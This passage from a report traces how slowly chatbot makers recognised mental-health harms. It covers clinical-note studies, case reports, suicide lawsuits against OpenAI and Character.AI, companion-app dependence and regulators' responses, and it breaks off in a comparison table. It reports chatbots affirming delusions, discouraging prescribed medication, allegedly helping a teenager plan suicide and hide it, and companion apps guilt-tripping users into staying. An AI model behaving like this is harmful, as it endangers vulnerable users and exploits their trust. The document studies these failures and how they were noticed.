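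In *AI and mental health*, Petrova (2026) describes how the researchers searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT suggested. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read these independently, discussed their disagreements, and concluded that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. The most common problems were worsened delusions (11 cases), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that might have helped, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

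The Danish team found 11 delusion cases among 54,000 patients, or 0.02%, which is close to Vanderbilt's 0.013%. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, since the Danish team used a looser standard of harm and searched for a narrower list of words. Both figures are probably too low. Petrova points out that Danish staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and that the search would have missed patients whose notes named only other products.

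Aarhus University's *New research* reports a clear increase over time in notes about potentially harmful chatbot use, which Østergaard attributed partly to greater awareness among the staff writing the notes. The paper describes the increase for all 181 matching notes, including harmless ones, and does not give dates for the 38 patients, so there are no Danish figures equivalent to Vanderbilt's four and 24. Privacy rules also kept the researchers from giving exact numbers for any group of fewer than five, which would make a quarterly count of so few cases difficult to publish.

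The Danish total still helps show when cases began, because staff wrote all the notes before most of the press coverage. But these staff may have been more alert to such cases than psychiatric staff elsewhere, because Østergaard works at the region's university hospital and had predicted them in 2023.

### The first case reports

Doctors often learn of a new problem from case reports, detailed accounts of individual patients in medical journals, so the date of the first reports shows roughly when the profession recognised it. For *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026) searched for publications from March 2000 to March 2026. All the clinical case reports they list date from 2025 or 2026.

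One of the earliest case reports describes a 60-year-old man who got wrong information from a chatbot, took sodium bromide in place of salt, and became paranoid. The bromide poisoned him, so the case involves bad medical advice rather than a chatbot reinforcing delusions.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient whose delusions developed in conversation with a chatbot. The team knew of no other published case at the time. The patient was a 26-year-old medical professional taking a prescribed stimulant. After 36 hours without sleep, she asked GPT-4o whether her dead brother had left behind an AI version of himself. It warned her that it could not replace him, but also listed his "digital footprints" and told her she was "at the edge of something". She was in a psychiatric hospital within hours of a second sleepless night. Three months after discharge she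 relapsed, while off her antipsychotic and short of sleep again. By then ChatGPT had switched her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

Case reports take time to appear. Caldwell and Ho submitted *Machine madness* (2025) on 15 August 2025, and the journal published it 137 days later, on 30 December. It describes a man whose psychosis coincided with drug use and long hours of working with AI. As late as June 2026, Shah and Morrin still called their report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026), one of the first. Their patient became manic after taking magic mushrooms, ketamine and cocaine. GPT-4o played down the possibility of mania and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. Shah and Morrin considered the drugs the more likely cause of his illness, though the chatbot's advice was one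 reason he refused treatment.

These reports also show how long a case can go on before it appears in a clinical note. The man in Shah and Morrin's report reached hospital about a week after his symptoms began. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages with a chatbot, going back to three months before her emergency visit. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who had been on medication for about six weeks with little improvement when his parents reported that he was becoming secretive. He was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot, which had encouraged him to stop taking his tablets.

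Chat logs would date the start of cases better than medical notes do. According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford plan to compare patients' logs with their treatment records to learn whether heavy chatbot use brings on psychosis or is an early sign of it. A medical note can't show which if it first records both on the same day.

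### The time to occur and the time to notice

The delay before doctors recognised these cases includes the time until the harm occurred and the time until somebody noticed it. The notes make it possible to estimate each separately. By mid-May 2024, Vanderbilt staff had written about four patients whom researchers later placed in the first group.

| Counted from | Counted to | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Fourth Vanderbilt case, by mid-May 2024 | at most 17 months |
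| Fourth Vanderbilt case | Emails to OpenAI executives, March 2025 | at least 9 months |
| Fourth Vanderbilt case | OpenAI's admission, 4 August 2025 | at least 14 months |
| Fourth Vanderbilt case | Report by Pierre and colleagues, late 2025 | about a year and a half or more |
| Fourth Vanderbilt case | Vanderbilt study, 7 October 2026 | at least 28 months |

The emails remain the first warning, because OpenAI could not see the hospital's notes and nobody had yet connected them. But the notes show that the first known harm came before GPT-4o, which is another reason to start counting OpenAI's recognition lag at the release of ChatGPT. This argument is weaker if some of the four patients were using another company's chatbot.

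Searching the records took little of this time. The Danish preprint appeared about five months after the last note it covered, and the Vanderbilt preprint about two months after. Østergaard's group had already used the same method to study how the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine affected patients. Anyone with access to the Vanderbilt notes could have run the same search in May 2024.

They would have found four patients in 17 months, probably seen by different clinicians, and might reasonably have thought each was an unusual case. Ten hospitals of that size would have had about 40 such patients in total if they resembled Vanderbilt.

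## Suicides linked to ChatGPT: recognition through the courts

Bereaved families made conversations about suicide public by suing after they read what their relatives had written to ChatGPT, whereas hospital notes about chatbots stayed private until researchers got permission to search them. On 26 August 2025, the day the first of these families sued, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

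### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), though another family had already sued Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots.

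*Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) summarises the complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT displaced Adam's family and friends as his confidant, urged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from them, and gave him practical help. Fortune (2025) reports that Adam allegedly first talked about suicide in December 2024 and that he made an attempt in March.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for harmful content, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to over 20 a week by April, when he had been spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. The complaint alleges that the memory feature had recorded his age, but that the software scored the last image he uploaded, on the day he died, at 0% for self-harm risk.

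If these figures are right, the first warning about Adam was in OpenAI's systems eight months before the company's admission. But the family sued before the two sides had exchanged evidence, so their lawyers may have produced some of the scores later by running the chats through OpenAI's public moderation tool. A score also helps only if somebody acts on it. The team that searched conversations for abuse was not yet looking for self-harm, and Adler found that similar software had detected the trouble in Allan Brooks's chats without any consequence.

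Two or three flags a week would hardly have stood out, since OpenAI later estimated that over a million users a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But a tenfold rise in flags on one 16-year-old's account should have been easier to spot.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the suit on 25 November 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said Adam had told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product, because its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. Jay Edelson,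 the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

Much of this is consistent with the complaint. By the family's count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, so it could have referred Adam to help 100 times and still given dangerous replies. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to show that the chatbot caused his death, but they also put him among the users the safeguards were meant to protect.

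The family and OpenAI disagree about which conversations matter. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said that the complaint had quoted the chats selectively and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December, OpenAI added that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed. If the court agrees, outsiders will be able to check both accounts against the unsealed part.

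Ostrovsky (2025) reported in Time that in October the family had amended its complaint to allege that OpenAI deliberately relaxed its rules. According to their lawyers' summary, *News Alert* (2025), earlier guidelines had told the model to refuse when a user discussed self-harm, but new ones issued on 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's release, told it not to "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025, the lawyers allege, OpenAI replaced a ban on encouraging self-harm with an instruction to take care in risky situations. They say that after this change Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to 300 a day in April, and the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%.

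OpenAI published these guidelines, so anyone can check the dates and the wording. Its motive is harder to establish. The lawyers say OpenAI wanted to keep users talking, but there are clinical reasons not to end such a conversation abruptly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) compares a hard refusal to a psychotherapist walking out of the room, and cites research on crisis lines suggesting that sudden disconnection can interrupt a caller's recovery. The February change is harder to defend if it removed as much as the lawyers allege. The timing also does not show that either change affected Adam, whose condition may have been getting worse anyway.

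### Why tests of single replies missed the weakness

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), posted on 26 August, said that parts of ChatGPT's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. The chatbot may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. OpenAI said it had learned this "over time" but gave no dates.

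When a user mentions suicide early in a conversation, that mention is most of the text the model responds to. Several hundred messages later, it is a small part of the text, surrounded by intimate exchanges whose tone the model tends to continue. If the user starts a new chat, the earlier mention may not be in the text the model receives.

The risk may also not be visible in any single message. Suppose a user tells ChatGPT on Monday that he wants to die, and on Thursday asks how to find a new home for his dog. A tester who sees only Thursday's question will approve a friendly list of animal shelters, while someone who has also read Monday's message would ask how he is.

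Long conversations are riskier even if the safeguards never weaken. If a model breaks its rules at random in one reply out of 1,000, it will score 99.9% on a test of single replies, but someone who receives 1,000 replies has a 63% chance of getting at least one reply that breaks them (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). According to Morrin and colleagues, Adam sent more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts.

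OpenAI's short tests made GPT-4o look safer than its longer ones did. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), GPT-4o has a perfect 1.000 on the standard self-harm test. On a newer set of longer conversations, it scored 0.849 where users expressed an intention to harm themselves and 0.735 where they asked for instructions. The newer set was deliberately harder, so length explains only part of the drop. In its safety document for GPT-5, published the same month, OpenAI conceded that the standard test no longer gave a useful signal of progress. The Raines cite that document in their complaint as evidence that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with one-off prompts.

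Outside researchers also overlooked long conversations. Fortune (2025) reported on a study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide, which did not attempt exchanges of several turns. Morrin and colleagues write that newer tests tend to use five turns, while harmful conversations often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. In February 2023, Microsoft had blamed long chats for the hostility of Bing, which was then running on an early OpenAI model. OpenAI therefore had a public example of a chatbot behaving badly in long chats two and a half years before it acknowledged the danger.

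### What OpenAI changed

In its August post, OpenAI said that human reviewers examined conversations in which users planned to hurt others. It mentioned no such review for users at risk of suicide, and said that it did not refer them to the police because it wanted to protect their privacy. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month and said it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

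The parental controls, introduced in September 2025, let parents restrict how a teenager uses ChatGPT and alert them if it detects possible distress. They were the first remedy that could warn somebody outside the conversation. They work only if a parent has set them up, and the Raines' lawyers dismissed them as ineffective.

OpenAI changed the model the following month. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated test rated 91% of the updated GPT-5's answers as compliant, against 77% for the August version. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. Morrin and colleagues describe a graph from a 40-turn test in which the August GPT-5, OpenAI's replacement for GPT-4o, still gave worse answers as the conversation went on, while the October version stayed steadier.

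In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate extended conversations. In May the company addressed warning signs in earlier chats. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes when a conversation contains signs of serious danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In the invented example, ChatGPT could consult a note about Monday's message on Thursday.

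OpenAI reported that these updates improved safe responses by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% across several conversations. It gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score suggests that some notes contain mistakes, and these can change how ChatGPT treats somebody in a later chat.

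Outsiders can also use the simulated conversations to track the default models across releases. A program plays a user in difficulty and adapts to the chatbot's answers, and the score is the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives these results for self-harm.

| Model | Compliant replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 update | 85.2% |
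| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 update | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | 91.1% |

OpenAI built the test from cases its models handled badly, so failures are far rarer in ordinary use. The share of bad replies tripled between the June update and GPT-5.6 Sol, from 3.3% to 9.9%, and OpenAI called the increase statistically significant. It released the model anyway because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. It promised to investigate the discrepancy.

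That decision is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise after the April 2025 update to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. Dangerous conversations are rare, so a trial on real traffic could easily miss a modest increase in bad replies. In OpenAI's favour, the August models still scored better than any version before June, and the company published the drop in scores. The same document included OpenAI's first dedicated tests for users under 18, in which GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 98.7% of difficult self-harm cases.

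### From one family to nine states

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accused OpenAI and Altman of negligence, wrongful death and product-liability failures, and alleged that the company had released GPT-4o without adequate safety measures. By late February 2026 a court had brought a number of the Californian cases into a single proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had said they would file more. In June, CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported a suit by a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death.

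Florida sued OpenAI the same month. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued. Their eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful, especially to children.

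*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the states rely on consumer protection law. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for teenagers and would continue to improve them, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average is a poor guide to the heaviest users, such as a boy who allegedly spent nearly four hours a day on it.

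Also on 14 October, four private plaintiffs sued in San Francisco with the help of Tech Justice Law. The advocacy organisation had already worked with other firms to file a dozen complaints against OpenAI. One suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026) says he had no history of mental illness, and alleges that over three months ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If that is accurate, software that looks for explicit talk of self-harm might have found little to flag until late in the conversations.

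On 1 December 2026 the public broadcaster KQED described the families' hopes for the San Francisco proceeding in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. More than 15 months after the Raines sued, it was still unclear whether the courts could hold OpenAI legally responsible.

### Lawsuits as a source of warnings

| Counted from | To OpenAI's admission about long conversations, 26 August 2025 |
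|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | almost 2 years 9 months |
| Release of GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | 15 months |
| First alleged talk of suicide, December 2024 | about 8 months |
| Adam Raine's death, 11 April 2025 | 137 days |
| The Raines' suit, 26 August 2025 | same day |

The suit seems to have brought the acknowledgement forward. OpenAI wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to do so now. Allan Brooks's complaints to the support desk had produced mostly generic replies, whereas a lawsuit names the chief executive, attracts reporters and obliges the company to answer.

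Litigation also reveals information that outsiders could not otherwise see. The Raine complaint published parts of a private conversation and drew attention to rule changes that few people had noticed. OpenAI's answer then disclosed the referrals and Adam's earlier history, which the public would not have learned from the complaint. If the cases proceed to an exchange of documents, the plaintiffs may also get internal records that show when staff knew.

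A wrongful death suit can only begin after somebody has died, and the family needs time to find the chats, hire lawyers and prepare a case. For the Raines this took four and a half months. Other families may never get into the account, or may not think to check it. The state suits do not depend on a particular family, but they draw on harms that were already public. Florida's suit came more than nine months after the Raines', and the other eight came more than a year after.

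Lawsuits also do not show how common the harm is. The Raines' lawyers quote an estimate by Altman that 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide before taking their own lives. That would be 78,000 a year, compared with the 16 or so complaints that Tech Justice Law has helped to bring, some by people who survived. ChatGPT may have made no difference to many of those 78,000, and may have helped other people who are still alive. Lawyers choose strong cases, so even a hundred suits would not show the proportion of these deaths to which ChatGPT contributed.

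Morrin and colleagues propose a system in which clinicians would send in brief reports of suspected chatbot-related episodes, patients would donate their transcripts, and researchers would link both to data on hospital admissions and self-harm. If clinicians asked about chatbots, the system would identify people who had not died and whose families had not sued.

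## Companion chatbots: two to three years from release to remedy

Some users turned ChatGPT into a confidant, though OpenAI built it to answer questions. Companies such as Replika and Character.AI design chatbots for companionship, to play a friend, a partner or a fictional character in a relationship that can last for years. Character.AI stopped under-18s from chatting freely with its characters 38 months after the service opened and 21 months after a 14-year-old user died. Signs of trouble at other companion apps went back about five years.

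### Conversations with no task to finish

People usually bring an assistant a task and can tell whether the answer worked, but a companion has no task to finish. Companies market companions as sources of friendship, emotional support and romance, according to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. Companies have a commercial reason to keep people talking. Thomas Rianlan, a co-founder of the companion app Chai, said his company had optimised its model "towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" (*'He Would Still Be Here'*, 2023, a Vice report copied in the AI Incident Database).

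*Emotional manipulation by AI companions*, an audit summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), examined how six major apps responded when users said goodbye. Five used manipulative tactics, such as making users feel guilty or role-playing an attempt to hold them back. These tactics increased engagement.

In practice, the uses of companions and assistants overlap. eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 in 2026, and only 8% had ever used a companion. But among those who had used either kind of chatbot, 54% had used one for companion-like purposes, such as talking about their feelings or asking for health advice.

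### How dependence builds up

According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), researchers who followed users of Replika, a companion app launched in 2017, found that they trusted it more and confided in it more deeply over time. Distressed or isolated people could become attached to a chatbot that comforted them. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) describes relationships that moved from superficial chat to emotional exploration and then to a stable bond.

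An invented case shows why this is hard to notice. A girl chats with a character for 20 minutes a day in January, and her daily use grows by ten minutes each month. By December she spends more than two hours a day on it, though no month was very different from the one before and no single message broke a rule. Her parents see only that she is on her phone.

A user who depends on a companion chatbot is unlikely to complain, because she enjoys the chats. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness and more problematic use. The dependence often becomes visible only when something interrupts the relationship.

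### Replika, 2020 to 2023

Around 2020, the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's language model. Replika's former head of AI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that use of the app boomed during the pandemic and that many users fell in love with their companions. Then Replika began charging for erotic messages. Steven Adler recalled distraught users writing on social media that they needed their companions "for managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies".

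OpenAI's staff argued about whether to keep supplying the app. Gretchen Krueger was among those who thought it too risky, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for "adult content". That rule covered the erotic messages but not users' dependence, which a companion that never mentioned sex could also have caused.

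Italy had barred Replika by March 2023, citing "real risks to children" and the app's storage of Italian minors' personal data. When Replika limited erotic roleplay, some users who had grown to depend on it had mental health crises, and the company restored the feature for some users. A remedy can therefore harm people who depend on a product. The longer a company takes to notice the dependence, the more people a sudden change is likely to hurt.

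### The death reported in March 2023

On 28 March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a father in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a chatbot on the Chai app. He had become increasingly anxious about the climate. La Libre, which had seen the chats, reported that Eliza almost always went along with his reasoning, told him that he loved it more than his wife, and did not try to dissuade him when he mentioned suicide. His wife discovered the chats only after his death. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* summarises the story.

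William Beauchamp, Chai's other co-founder, said his team had "worked around the clock" on a fix from the moment it heard. The app would now direct people who expressed suicidal thoughts to prevention services. Vice tested the new version and still obtained harmful material about suicide by asking for it directly.

The fix also seems not to have lasted. eSafety required Chai to explain how it had handled such messages between July and September 2025, and found that it did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their prompts. Chai used a separate model to tell people that their text was inappropriate. A later update may have removed the 2023 feature, or the feature may never have covered enough messages. More than two years after its original promise, Chai listed redirecting some harmful prompts among the improvements it had made or planned.

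### Character.AI from release to settlement

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. Users talk to characters that they or other users have created, based on celebrities, fiction or their own ideas. aggregoctt's *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, a reposted news article, dates the original outlet's first coverage of the service to September 2022. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company's October 2026 court papers refer to a "4-year lifespan as an active platform", which fits that date.

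| Date | Event | Months since release |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Public release | 0 |
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, dies by suicide | 17 |
| October 2024 | His mother, Megan Garcia, sues; the company announces its first changes | 25 |
| December 2024 | The company announces parental controls and other features for teenagers | 27 |
| May 2025 | A federal judge lets the suit proceed | 32 |
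| October 2025 | The company announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s | 37 |
| November 2025 | The ban takes effect | 38 |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle | 40 |

The count starts at release because Character.AI offered humanlike relationships from the beginning. The 17 months to the first known death include the time Sewell spent using the service, which was several months according to The Decoder's *AI chatbot company Character.ai adds safety measures after suicide of teen user*.

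The company had some information before Sewell died. By January 2024, a character called "Psychologist" had received 78 million messages in a year, so many people were evidently using the service for something like therapy. The Belgian death had been public for eleven months when he died. It involved Chai, a competitor that also let users choose or create characters and form a bond with them.

### What the company changed, and how it explained the changes

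Character.AI first responded on 23 October 2024, writing that it was "heartbroken" and took safety very seriously. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* lists the changes, which included better detection of inappropriate content and a pop-up directing users to a suicide prevention line when the software detected certain keywords. Keyword detection would miss much of what Garcia complained about. ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit* describes screenshots in which the chatbot confessed its love for Sewell and urged him to "come home to me as soon as possible", a phrase containing no word that a keyword filter would look for.

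Less than a month later, the company published a second set of promises. Harrison Dupré reported in Futurism that this followed revelations about characters with suicide and paedophilia themes. A third set came on 12 December, after more families had sued. According to *Character.AI retrains chatbot for teen safety following lawsuits* (2024), it included parental controls, a notice after an hour's use and clearer reminders that the characters were not real people.

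Most of these measures dealt with content, which outsiders could also see. Users publish their characters, so journalists can search for them. In 2024 the BBC found characters impersonating two dead British teenagers, and in October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found one based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. But journalists could not look up how many teenagers were spending every evening with a character that broke no rules.

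The company's explanation changed on 29 October 2025, when it announced the ban. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it said that news reports and regulators had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This statement, made 37 months after release, is the closest the company came to acknowledging that the conversations themselves might be the problem, though it presented the concern as other people's. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told the New York Times that for teenagers "chatbots are not the way for entertainment".

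Character.AI first limited under-18s to two hours a day, then lowered the limit over the following weeks and ended the chats by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It also introduced age checks. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but warned about the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent. The gradual reduction was presumably gentler than Replika's change in 2023, though four weeks is a short time to give up a relationship. Jain also objected that the features that foster dependence remained in place for adults.

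The age checks mattered because the earlier protections for teenagers depended on users giving their real age. Fewer than 10% of Character.AI's 20 million monthly users said they were under 18. eSafety found that in the three months before the announcement, none of the four companion services it questioned had robust age checks, so a child who claimed to be an adult could use the adult version. The remedy may have come later in some countries. eSafety's guide gives 25 November 2025 as the end of open-ended chat for under-18s, but eSafety later reported that Character.AI withdrew the feature from Australian children in early 2026.

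### Were these users already vulnerable?

Sewell had been struggling with his mental health, and the Belgian man's wife had worried about him before he started talking to Eliza. As with Adam Raine, that makes it harder to show that a chatbot caused either death. The Belgian man's wife and his psychiatrist believed he would have lived without the chatbot. The psychiatrist's opinion deserves some weight because he or she had treated the man, but neither the psychiatrist nor the wife could test that belief.

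Guingrich and Graziano (2025) point out in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that people who seek out companion chatbots often say they do so because they are lonely and want to connect with someone. Companies that sell companionship should therefore expect many vulnerable customers and protect them.

Companions may also help some of these people. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) cites evidence that they can reduce loneliness, ease distress and improve mood. Common Sense Media accepts that Character.AI may help with loneliness but warns that the claim rests on "shaky ground".

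In a controlled trial, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, for better or worse. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

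That is good evidence that companions are not addictive for everyone. But the minimum use was three and a half hours in total over three weeks, and the participants had not sought out a companion. The youngest was 18, so the trial also provides little evidence about teenagers.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots intensively in the first survey tended to do so in the second, and they also confided more in chatbots and relied on them more for companionship. Of the 331 who were still using chatbots, 173 had described a companion-like relationship in the first survey, and 217 did so in the second.

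Sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being, mostly because heavier users spent less time with other people. Users whose interaction was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, and each standard deviation of time with people was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Together, these imply a loss of roughly 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small to notice in an individual.

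Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time with people and later well-being in the same survey, so the direction of the effect is as uncertain as in the trial OpenAI ran with MIT. Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and those who did may have differed from the rest. A small average effect can also hide severe harm to a few people.

Zhang and colleagues began their first survey in September 2024, two years after Character.AI's release, and published in September 2026, four years after it. The company would have had to start a study that followed users for a year at release to have results by late 2023.

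### What the settlements left unproved

Garcia's suit was the first of several against Character.AI. In Texas, two families alleged that its chatbots had psychologically abused their children, and that one had encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. Google was a defendant too. The families' lawyers argued that Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology at Google and left after it refused to release a chatbot they had made. In August 2024 Google rehired both founders and licensed some of the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal.

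On 7 January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle Garcia's case and the suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that the filings contain no admission of liability and that the terms were not public. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case.

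No court therefore decided whether the conversations contributed to Sewell's death. The May 2025 ruling had only let the claims go forward. The settlement also left open whether strict liability applies to chatbots, as Garcia had argued. Under that rule, a company can be liable for harm without proof that it was careless. The law professor John McGinnis opposes it, arguing that courts cannot weigh all the consequences and that the rule might discourage AI systems that do more good than harm. His argument has some force here if companion chatbots help many lonely people, but it does not excuse a company that was careless.

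The settlements also removed the best opportunity to obtain internal records showing when the company learned of the harms. Outsiders can still say only that it knew by October 2024.

### Regulators in 2025 and 2026

By October 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was questioning seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, about how their chatbots affect children. On 16 October eSafety sent legal notices to Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI. Chub AI withdrew from Australia, and Chai told eSafety that it had no free access there as of 8 March 2026, the day before most of the country's new codes on age-restricted material took effect.

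The companies' answers to eSafety also show that complaints alerted them to little of the problem. Between July and September 2025, Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports worldwide about self-harm material. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning. At that rate, Character.AI would have about 30,000 such users in a week when all 20 million of its monthly users were active. The two figures are not directly comparable, because users report content that breaks the rules, not their own suicidal planning. Character.AI had 37 people working on trust and safety, about one for every 540,000 monthly users.

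Several American states began investigating Character.AI after Garcia sued. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The lawsuits were probably only part of the cause, since Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed its collapse on high development costs. Two days later, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale must protect children and users' data. They alleged that Character.AI had marketed itself as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

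In late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the planned sale of users' chats. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. The data included risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to flagged users. The date of the earliest scores would matter for the lag, because a score from 2023 would be an internal warning predating the first lawsuit.

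On 2 December the company announced a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had bid more than $32 million for the platform. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the sale excludes the accounts and data of under-18s and the buyer is committed to high safety standards. But in October the Illinois Attorney General's Office had warned in *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that the limits on minors were voluntary and a new owner could reverse them. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

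## The lags compared: what separates days from years

Developers took from 17 hours to just over three years to acknowledge the harms described so far. The table lists the cases from the shortest recognition lag to the longest. A question mark means a date is approximate, alleged or disputed, or a remedy only partly worked.

| Case | Release | First warning | Acknowledgement | Remedy | Release to warning | Warning to acknowledgement | Acknowledgement to remedy |
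|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, antisemitic posts | 7 Jul 2025? | 8 Jul 2025 | 8 Jul 2025 | 8 Jul 2025 | hours | hours | same day |
| Tay | 23 Mar 2016 | 23 Mar 2016 | 24 Mar 2016 | 24 Mar 2016 | hours | about 1 day | same day |
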